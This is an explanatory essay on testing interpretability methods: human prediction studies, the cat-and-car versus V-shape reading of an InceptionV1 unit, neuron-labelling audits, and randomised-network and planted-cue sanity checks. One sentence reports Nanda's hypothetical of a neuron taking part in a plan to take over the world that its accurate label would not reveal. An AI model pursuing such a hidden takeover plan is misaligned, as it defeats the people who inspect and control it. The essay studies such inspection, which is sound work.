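Three studies measured what people could predict from pictures of a unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed ten participants nine images that activated a channel of InceptionV1 strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These reference images were sometimes feature visualisations and sometimes photographs. The participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose which they thought activated the channel more.

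Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Crowd workers and experts saw two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and judged which square changed a unit's activation more.

| Task | With synthesised images | With photographs | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
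| Choose between two photographs, nine references per extreme | 82% | 92% | 50% (chance) |
| The same, one reference per extreme | 65% | 73% | 50% (chance) |
| Choose between two covered squares | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

Photographs did better in the first task, perhaps partly because the test images were photographs too. In the last row, people were right 60 per cent of the time with no reference images, presumably because they guessed that covering the main object would matter most. The images added only about eight percentage points.

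In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine vision models. Larger models and larger training sets did not make units easier to predict, and no model did better than GoogLeNet.

None of these tasks requires a label, because a participant can match a new photograph to the references by resemblance, without deciding what the references have in common. If a unit's strongest examples are cats and cars, someone shown a grid of them would correctly choose a new photograph of a cat over one of a lake, whether the unit detects cats or something that cats' faces share with the fronts of cars. Correct choices can therefore show that a grid helps people predict strong responses, but not which label is right.

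### The cat-and-car unit

That unit is a real one, 4e:55 in InceptionV1. *Zoom In* presented it in 2020 as polysemantic because it responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability research company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the unit. The newsletter thezvi quotes him describing how he looked again at a grid he had seen hundreds of times and asked what one thing it might show. He decided almost at once that the unit detects V shapes.

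Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that this took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. Defenders of trained judgement would expect that speed from an expert, but he had the same training during the years when he read the grid the other way.

The grid was the same both times, so it can't be used to choose between the readings. Images from outside the grid are better evidence. Head Topics reports that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the unit, while round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds V-shaped flames and foxes' faces. Hindustan Times gives two negative examples, a dobermann's face and a snail's shell.

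Of these examples, the pool table and the flames are the strongest evidence, because nobody who believed in a cat-and-car unit would have expected them. They also count against a third reading, "face", which would otherwise fit quite well, since headlights look a bit like eyes. A fox looks too much like a cat to tell the readings apart, and neither reading would lead anyone to expect a response to a snail's shell. The dobermann is harder to interpret. It counts against "animal with a pointed face", but a dobermann's head is a long wedge, and if the unit had responded to it, the photograph could easily have appeared among the supporting examples. Cats' legs also don't obviously form a V.

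It also matters how many V-shaped things leave the unit inactive. Most photographs contain a V somewhere, in a roof, a collar or the branches of a tree, so someone who looks for Vs in the images that strongly activate the unit will find them.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. Head Topics reports that in the new version, the unit still detects cats and cars, and the V shape is the feature they share. This could mean that the unit responds to cats and cars only because they contain a V, which is the original claim in milder words. It could also mean that a cat or a car adds to the response beyond what its V contributes. The two readings imply different responses to new photographs, as the table shows.

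| New photographs | Cat and car unit | V-shape unit | V-shape unit with an extra response to cats and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow cat's face, car with a pointed front | High | High | High |
| Round-faced Persian cat, flat-fronted car | High | Low | Middling |
| Slice of pizza, paper aeroplane | Low | High | Middling |
| Dinner plate, snail's shell | Low | Low | Low |

A blind test would concentrate on the two middle rows. Supporters of each reading would first have to define it precisely enough that the results could contradict it, including how wide an angle still counts as a V and how much of the picture the V has to fill. Someone else would then collect the photographs from a source that neither side had searched. People who didn't know the activations would rate how V-shaped each main object is, so whether the dobermann counts as V-shaped would be decided before anyone knew the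 result. The researchers would also have to decide in advance how to combine the activations at all positions into one number, and publish every photograph with its activation.

Drawings like those *Zoom In* used for curve detectors would also help. Plain Vs of different widths and orientations would show whether the unit responds to the shape without fur, metal or headlights. If it responded weakly to drawn Vs but strongly to photographed ones, the label "V shape" would be incomplete or wrong.

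From the published examples, the V-shape reading seems more likely than a purely arbitrary mixture of cats and cars, though the extra response to cats and cars remains unexplained. Even confirming the V-shape reading would not establish that single units are the right things to label. *Zoom In*'s curve detectors are among the best-studied units in InceptionV1, but *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more of them in the early layers, which researchers can't see by examining one neuron at a time. So even if every neuron had an accurate label, the labels could still leave out something the network represents.

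### Counting neurons with one meaning

Cammarata claims more broadly that most neurons are like 4e:55, and that a neuron's apparently unrelated responses usually developed from one idea. He calls this recursive generalisation. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

He gives audit figures for two language models, and their denominators differ.

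| Model | What he counted | One main meaning or job | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons, out of 307,200 | About 70% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | About 90% | About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood |

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. A unit in InceptionV1 outputs zero or a positive number, so it has only one pole to describe. In Qwen3-32B, as in most recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which can be negative. The neuron can therefore push the model's later calculations in opposite directions on different inputs. The audit evaluates the positive and negative poles separately.

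This makes 90 per cent of poles a weaker result than 90 per cent of neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 0.9² = 81 per cent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and even then the two jobs could be unrelated. A neuron with strong positive activations on legal contracts and strong negative ones on recipes would count as two successes, although *Zoom In* would probably have called it polysemantic.

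The GPT-2 XL figure has a sampling error of about four points either way, but Cammarata acknowledges that there is much more uncertainty about what counts as one meaning. Counting weaker activations brings in more related things. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small. He describes any single score as a rough guide.

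The figures are preliminary and come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in them. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the count, though it isn't evidence that the figures are wrong.

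According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The definition affects whether the "iy" neuron belongs in the 90 per cent, because people can treat its responses to a spelling and to a phrase about home repairs as one job with offshoots or as separate meanings.

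Cammarata anticipates this objection, arguing that little depends on where the line is drawn and that it matters more why things share a neuron. That is a fair defence of his theory, but the percentage still depends entirely on the line. Researchers can avoid this argument by describing a neuron at whatever length is needed, then reporting both the length and how well the description predicts new activations. A loose label predicts poorly because it implies responses that don't occur.

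An example quoted by thezvi shows how an odd label for a neuron could pass a test. The neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The addresses contained "pr" words when decoded. This explanation can be tested, even though it sounds like one found after the fact. If it is right, the neuron should fire on other "pr" words encoded in Base64, but not on encoded words without "pr".

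Nanda also worries that a label may be incomplete. Hindustan Times reports his example of a neuron for pointed objects that takes part in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The label "pointed objects" could be accurate and still reveal nothing about the plan.

### Labels written and scored by language models

Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the work at OpenAI in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, using GPT-4 on every neuron of GPT-2 XL. Their method has three steps:

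1. GPT-4 reads passages in which each token appears with the neuron's activation, and writes a short description.
2. A second copy of the model, which sees only the description, predicts the activation for each token of other passages.
3. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, and around 0 if the description is useless.

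Only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons scored above 0.7 on a test that mixed strongly activating passages with random ones. News reports compare this figure with the recent 70 and 90 per cent. Thezvi points out that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures measure different things. A neuron could fail the 2023 test because it had no clear meaning, because GPT-4 described it badly, or because GPT-4 couldn't turn a good description into numbers. The recent audits instead test whether a neuron has one main function.

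Both percentages describe GPT-2 XL, whose weights did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent comes entirely from better tools and a different standard. It is not known how much each contributed. Finding out would require rerunning the old test with the new descriptions.

Many published labels still come from a single reading of the examples. A Neuronpedia page labels a feature of Llama 3.1 8B "instances of the phrase 'clean up' and related variations". The page also lists the model that wrote the label, gpt-4o-mini, and the text the dashboard draws on, which is 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about three million tokens. This is useful, and more than most figures provide. But "related variations" could include "tidy up", "cleaned the kitchen" or "cleanup crew", and each reading would give different predictions about when the feature activates.

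By late 2026 some researchers had gone further and let AI agents run experiments on a neuron before describing it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, did this as a companion to Cammarata's essay, who is also one of the paper's five authors. They studied another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results neither check the Qwen3-32B audit directly nor bear on 4e:55. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

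- **Detection.** A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** Switching a neuron off made the model's predictions worse. Replacing its strong activations with ones simulated from the description undid 73 per cent of the damage that it was possible to undo.
- **Writing inputs.** From the descriptions, a model wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

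Simulation is the most demanding of these, because it penalises errors according to how much they affect the model. The third result is good evidence that a description identifies something that drives the neuron, though other things may drive it too. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, and that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what someone treats as a single concept. They therefore group a neuron's responses mainly by the other neurons it works with, and find that most neurons have either one such group or one that matters far more than the rest. This answers part of Nanda's objection, because the grouping no longer depends only on whether two passages seem alike to a reader.

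### What a high score can miss

A label can miss a neuron's rare second meaning and still score well. Tigges and colleagues mention a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado" mode. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a sample of 1,000 tokens such a neuron has an activation of 10 on 95 mentions of Colorado and 5 mentions of tornadoes, and 0 on everything else. The label "Colorado" would then have a correlation of 0.97 with the real activations. That is excellent for most purposes, but an inspector looking for rare and dangerous behaviour cares about the cases the label leaves out. Another label, "words ending in -ado", would fit all the examples and score 1. Checking that label would require testing the neuron on another word with that ending, such as "avocado".

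Random text is an easy comparison because a label as loose as "American states" would do nearly as well as "Colorado". Accuracy against random text can also overstate how well a label would perform in use. Suppose that a judge is wrong about 5 per cent of active passages and 5 per cent of inactive ones, and that a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2 per cent of the passages it flagged would be active.

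Most scores also concentrate on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this by showing that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the layers they studied raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. This is a good defence for the model's general behaviour, but an average over ordinary text is weaker evidence about the few occasions when a weak activation might change a decision.

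The largest gap in these scores is that they usually test only when a neuron fires and leave out its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined neurons by what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Someone who saw only the two prompts would call the neuron polysemantic, although it makes the same word more likely in both.

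That neuron does this work through its negative activations, so a page showing only its highest activations would leave out the relevant examples. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata from outside his company, but only on concepts contributed at the same time. A neuron that contributed one concept on one prompt and an unrelated concept on another would not be counted, and a label that named only the first concept would still be wrong for the second prompt.

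## Testing images against random networks

A heatmap can outline a dog neatly, and a label can predict which passages activate a feature, without either depending on anything the network learned. To check, researchers repeat the whole procedure on a null network that they know lacks the mechanism, usually one with the same architecture and random weights. If its pictures look just as convincing, such pictures are not evidence of something learned. The test estimates how often a convincing picture appears when the claim is false, which is one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio and which people would otherwise have to guess.

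### Randomising the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two versions of the test for heatmaps. The first replaces the network's weights:

1. Make a heatmap of a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the heatmap again with the same settings.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until every weight is random.
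4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the first.

To find out which layers a heatmap depends on, the researchers also randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. A quicker variant randomises every layer at once.

In the second version, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might have the label 8, and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for over 95 per cent of them. This network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a heatmap of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

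### Which heatmaps changed

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and of smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothes. They shuffled labels only for the smaller networks. Besides the methods described earlier, they tested guided backpropagation, which calculates the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers. They also tested guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the result of guided backpropagation by a Grad-CAM map.

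They measured similarity in four ways: the rank correlation of the signed pixel scores, the rank correlation of their absolute values, structural similarity, and a comparison of the edge directions in the two maps.

| Method | Effect of random weights | Effect of shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Clear change | Clear change |
| Grad-CAM | Clear change | The map becomes more disconnected |
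| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the input's shape remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost none | Some, but most of the digit stays highlighted |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost none | – |

The researchers concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test, while the two guided methods fail it. For integrated gradients, the result depends on the measure. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the unsigned correlation stayed high, and a viewer could still make out a bird after several stages of randomisation. Grad-CAM's pass also depends on the measure, since by structural similarity its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the guided methods.

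The outline remains in integrated gradients because pixels that match the baseline always score 0. With a black baseline, a white digit on a black background therefore gives a digit-shaped map whatever the weights are.

Some of the other outlines come from the network's design. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a network with a single layer, which runs one 3 × 3 detector at every position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In a patch of even sky, these units are all in the same state, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes and so does the gradient, even if the detector's weights are random. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

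### Other reasons a heatmap might stay the same

Randomising a network's weights can leave a heatmap largely unchanged for reasons that have little to do with the heatmap method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A random network might respond mainly to the digit too, in which case the heatmaps for the trained and random networks should both highlight it.

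They treat the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns to look for and which images the researchers test. They therefore define the effect of training on the heatmap for an image *x* as an average over tasks:

effect(*x*) = Σₜ [*S*(*x*; *M*ₜ) − *S*(*x*; *M*′)] × P(*t* | *x*)

Here *S* is the heatmap, *M*ₜ is a network trained on task *t*, *M*′ is a random network, and P(*t* | *x*) is the probability that the image came from that task. The original test used only ordinary tasks, for which the difference in brackets may be small.

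Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which the difference between the images for trained and random networks should be large. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to spot the deletions. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. They also combined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test on these tasks.

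The paper relies on example maps, not similarity scores, but the examples are enough to show that training can change the maps guided backpropagation produces. That doesn't make its maps of ordinary photographs more trustworthy. If a random network and a trained one give the same map of a bird, the map is no evidence that the trained network learned to use the bird, even if the maps match because of the choice of photograph.

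A heatmap can also change for bad reasons. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, show that structural similarity rewards noise. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*),

where σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps in a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. For two maps of independent noise the covariance is about 0, so the similarity is close to 0 as well. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they pass.

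Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should often stay partly the same. Randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, and if those layers ignore a pixel, nothing above them can respond to it. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights happen to give the strong group a positive effect on a unit in the next layer. By the paper's formula, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that the weak group's effect will be at least as large. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have connections that copy activations past a layer. After the researchers randomised one such layer, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals, so the network itself had changed only partly.

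They compared the test with another, in which they blurred the regions each method scored highest and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient and integrated gradients, reversing the earlier ranking. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether it affects a heatmap at all, not to rank methods that pass.

That seems the right use of the test. But the argument about surviving layers can't explain why guided backpropagation hardly changed even at the last step, when every weight was random. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation, that the images contained only one obvious thing to highlight, could still account for that result.

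### Repaired versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) combines fixes from earlier critics with two new ones.

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| Dropping signs, or scaling by the minimum and maximum, distorts the comparison | Keep the signs and divide by the root mean square of the scores |
| The lower layers survive | Start randomising at the input end, or randomise everything at once |
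| Noise counts as sensitivity | Average out the noise first (Smooth MPRT), or stop measuring similarity (Efficient MPRT) |

In Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for "model parameter randomisation test"), the researchers average each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the photograph, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing networks. Gradient methods looked less sensitive with this averaging, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. The effect on the overall comparison was modest. For the classifier VGG-16, the largest gap in similarity between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

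Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and asks whether the heatmap has become more disordered. The software sorts the pixel scores into bins and calculates the entropy *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of pixels in bin *i*. The result is

(*H*_random − *H*_trained) / *H*_trained.

If the trained network's scores fall equally into two bins and the random network's into four, the relative difference in entropy is (log 4 − log 2) / log 2 = 1. A faithful method should give a positive value, because there is less to explain in a random network.

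This no longer rewards noise, but it also ignores where the scores fall in the image. If randomisation moved all the high scores from a dog to the grass behind it, each bin would hold the same share as before and the result would be 0, even though the heatmap had changed completely.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best. Even when every weight was random, no method's maps became as disordered as randomly generated scores. The researchers conclude that all ten underperform in absolute terms. That conclusion is too harsh if a random network still responds to some pixels more than others, because a faithful map of that network would have some structure.

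### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders trained on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They used several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
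|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | Replaced each weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but kept the learned numbers that represent each token |
| Step 0 | Used the weights from before training began |
| Control | Kept the trained weights but fed in fresh noise for every token |

In the control, the same word gets different numbers each time it appears, so a feature has no consistent word to respond to.

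For each autoencoder, a language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features. It then used each label to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activated the feature. The score is roughly the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control stayed near 0.5. Random versions of the smallest models did relatively worse. The random versions were also broadly closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. Another common measure is how much the model's predictions suffer when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones, but it can't be used for this comparison because a random model predicts badly either way.

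Individual examples show how labels can mislead. In a fully re-randomised model, one feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic label described nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. Someone who read only the label would think a random network represented a fairly abstract concept. Other features of random models responded to "small", "tasks" or "papers".

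Heap and colleagues had expected features to be more complex in trained models than in random ones, and found some evidence of this. They used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens, with 0 meaning that it responded to only one. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. It was also high in the control, because those features responded to no token consistently. High entropy therefore suggests complex features only when the label also predicts the activations well, as it did in the trained model.

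One of two suggested explanations for the readable features of random networks is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves. Text is sparse because any passage involves only a few of all possible words and topics. If the activations are *x* = *Dz*, where *D* is a matrix and *z* is a list of mostly inactive features, a layer that multiplies them by random weights *W* produces *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The output still depends on the same sparse list *z*, which an autoencoder can find.

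The second explanation is that random networks make data sparser. The researchers passed artificial data through a small random network and found that an autoencoder could describe the output with few active features. This worked almost as well for unstructured noise as for data with a sparse structure. The researchers found some evidence for both explanations but did not settle which matters more.

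They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. An earlier test by Bricken and colleagues distinguished trained from random weights in a one-layer model, as did a study of models that play chess. As with the choice of seed, the result matters most for captions that make strong claims. A feature of a random network can respond to "small" even though the network has not learned the concept of size.

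### The dead salmon and the film reviews

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper since revised, extends this argument to interpretability as a whole. Its title refers to the 2009 brain-scan study of a dead salmon mentioned earlier. The researchers showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and supposedly asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many places in the scan without correcting for the number of tests, and so found some whose signal seemed related to the task.

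The paper recreates the effect in a BERT model with random weights, using 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. The researchers averaged each sentence's activations in every layer and found the principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most. In a grid of layers and components, they coloured every cell whose correlation with positive or negative sentiment had a *p*-value below 0.05. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect.) They deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and the resulting grid has coloured cells much like those in a brain scan.

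They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the sentiment from the activations, and it did better than guessing. This result is harder to dismiss than the grid, because correcting for multiple tests would not remove it. But even a random network gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different activations, so a classifier can learn to tell them apart. The probe therefore shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that the network computes it.

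The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. The examples in the last column come from earlier sections.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the seed, data or settings, or lacks a correction for many tests | A LIME heatmap that changes with the random seed |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | An attribution graph made up mostly of error nodes |
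| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | A grid that fits both "cats and cars" and "V shapes" |
| Mismatch with the claim | The measurement concerns something other than the claim | Treating "Spanish" in a readout as proof that the model is using it |

The BERT grid combines estimation error with a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the first, and null networks with much of the second.

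### How many null networks a test needs

To turn the comparison into a statistical test, researchers choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a label's success at predicting activations. They calculate it for the trained network and for several null networks. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (1 + number of null networks).

The 1s count the trained network itself. If training made no difference, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among all the scores. If three of 99 null networks match or beat the trained one, *p* = 4/100 = 0.04. If none does, *p* = 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 null networks. With 20, the smallest is about 0.048.

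*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests, each with 100 null networks. Probes for sentiment did better than guessing in every layer of trained BERT, but they did not differ significantly from probes on random versions in any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random versions only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word and remains after they pass through random layers.

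In the third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. The researchers kept the learned word representations and randomised only the layers above them. The word representations alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. After the random layers this fell to about 38 per cent, and the last few trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. Unlike a completely random network, this null network separates what the trained layers add from what the word representations already contain.

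A figure that displays the best of many features needs a stricter test. If a researcher tests 1,000 features at the 0.05 level and none is real, about 50 will still pass. If 80 pass, perhaps 30 are real, but the test doesn't show which.

For 1,000 features, the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would require *p* ≤ 0.00005 for each feature, and reaching that value takes at least 19,999 null networks. The researcher could instead record only the best score among 1,000 features in each null network and compare the trained network's features with those maxima. With 99 null networks, a feature that beats every maximum has *p* = 0.01, already corrected for the search. The researcher also does not have to decide which random feature corresponds to which trained one. This method takes a lot of computation for autoencoders, because the researcher has to train a new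 one for every null network.

### Why beating a random network is a low bar

The dead-salmon paper calls comparison with random networks a low bar because it doesn't address non-identifiability. The paper's smallest example has an input *X*, which is 0 or 1, and two units, *A* and *B*, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so it always equals *X*.

The output is still correct if a researcher switches off either *A* or *B* alone, so a graph with only *A* and a graph with only *B* both reproduce it perfectly. Either graph could easily beat a random network, yet they show different units producing the output. Preferring the simpler graph doesn't help, because each has one unit.

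An experiment on the original network would settle which graph is right, but testing more null networks would not. If the researcher sets *A* to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the graph with only *B* does not predict. Setting *B* to 1 rules out the graph with only *A* in the same way, leaving the graph with both.

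## Testing images against known answers and interventions

Comparing images of a trained network with images of a random one can reveal which would look convincing whatever the network had learned. The comparison can't show whether an image highlights the right thing, because that requires knowing what the right thing is. Some researchers therefore plant a cue in the training data that the network has to use. Others change the input or the network and check whether the output responds as it should if the image is accurate.

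### Photographs with a planted cue

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. To check what each relied on, they tested both on scenes without the pasted objects. The object classifier's accuracy fell from 91 per cent to about 10 per cent, which is chance, while the scene classifier's accuracy rose slightly.

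A heatmap of the same picture should therefore give the dog a higher score for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. Yang and Kim measured this difference and added two tests of scene classifiers:

- The dog hides useful scenery, so its region should score lower with the dog than without it.
- They adjusted a dog's pixels until adding it barely changed the classifier's output. Adding this dog should barely change the region's score either.

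Grad-CAM did well on all three tests. The plain gradient did well on the last two but poorly on the first, so the ranking of methods depends on the test. In the last test, most other methods gave the irrelevant dog a much higher score in over 80 per cent of images.

A network may ignore a planted cue if it can get the answer another way. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to Yang and Kim's design in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* A scene classifier can recognise a bamboo forest by the bamboo, even if every bamboo forest in the training data contains a dog. Yang and Kim had partly dealt with this by measuring how much accuracy fell when the dog was removed. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut accuracy on them from 97 to 78 per cent. When all ten kinds of scene had dogs, it cut accuracy only from 95 to 93 per cent.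 These figures can be used to compare one network with another, but not to determine what share of a heatmap the dog should get.

Zhou and colleagues built a dataset that a network could classify accurately only by using a cue they had added. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and randomly assigned each photograph one of two labels. They then altered part of every photograph with the first label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring it or shifting its colours. The birds did not predict the labels, so a network that ignored the alteration could expect only 50 per cent accuracy. With 200 test photographs, its chance of reaching 95 per cent would be less than one in 10⁴³.

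They trained 100 networks this way, and 70 of them exceeded 95 per cent. For these, nearly all of a heatmap's total score should fall in the region where the alteration could appear. The best method, SHAP, put 69 per cent there on average. The region covered 40 per cent of the image on average, so a random heatmap would have put about 40 per cent there. With SHAP, a pixel inside the region therefore scored only about three times as much as one outside it.

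The expected 100 per cent may be too strict for some alterations. A network may detect that part of a photograph is too bright by comparing it with the rest, in which case pixels outside the region do affect the output. This objection applies less to a watermark, which a network can recognise without such a comparison. Heatmaps also showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can use either. This could mislead someone who wants to know why a network gave a negative answer.

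The same approach works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network learned to tell the two groups apart with over 97 per cent accuracy. Its attention weights, which researchers often use to shade the important words, gave the articles 8.6 per cent of the total, only slightly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. Shading based on these weights therefore wouldn't lead a reader to the articles. The network mixed information from neighbouring words before it calculated the weights, so it may have used the articles through the weights on other words.

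Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first try their chosen method on a network that must use a known cue, such as a watermark. A method that fails this dry run is a poor choice for the real network. Passing is weaker evidence, because a watermark may be easier to show than whatever the real network uses.

### Cues that nobody has mentioned

A spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. In a dry run, the developers know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when they don't.

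The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class. They called a network faulty if adding that cue to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time. They then compared heatmaps by structural similarity. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age.

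| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, X-ray with tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network, X-ray with tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| X-ray without tag: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

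The first row suggests that heatmaps can confirm a suspicion about the tag. But the values in the second row aren't much lower, so a highlighted tag is only modest evidence that the network relies on it. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

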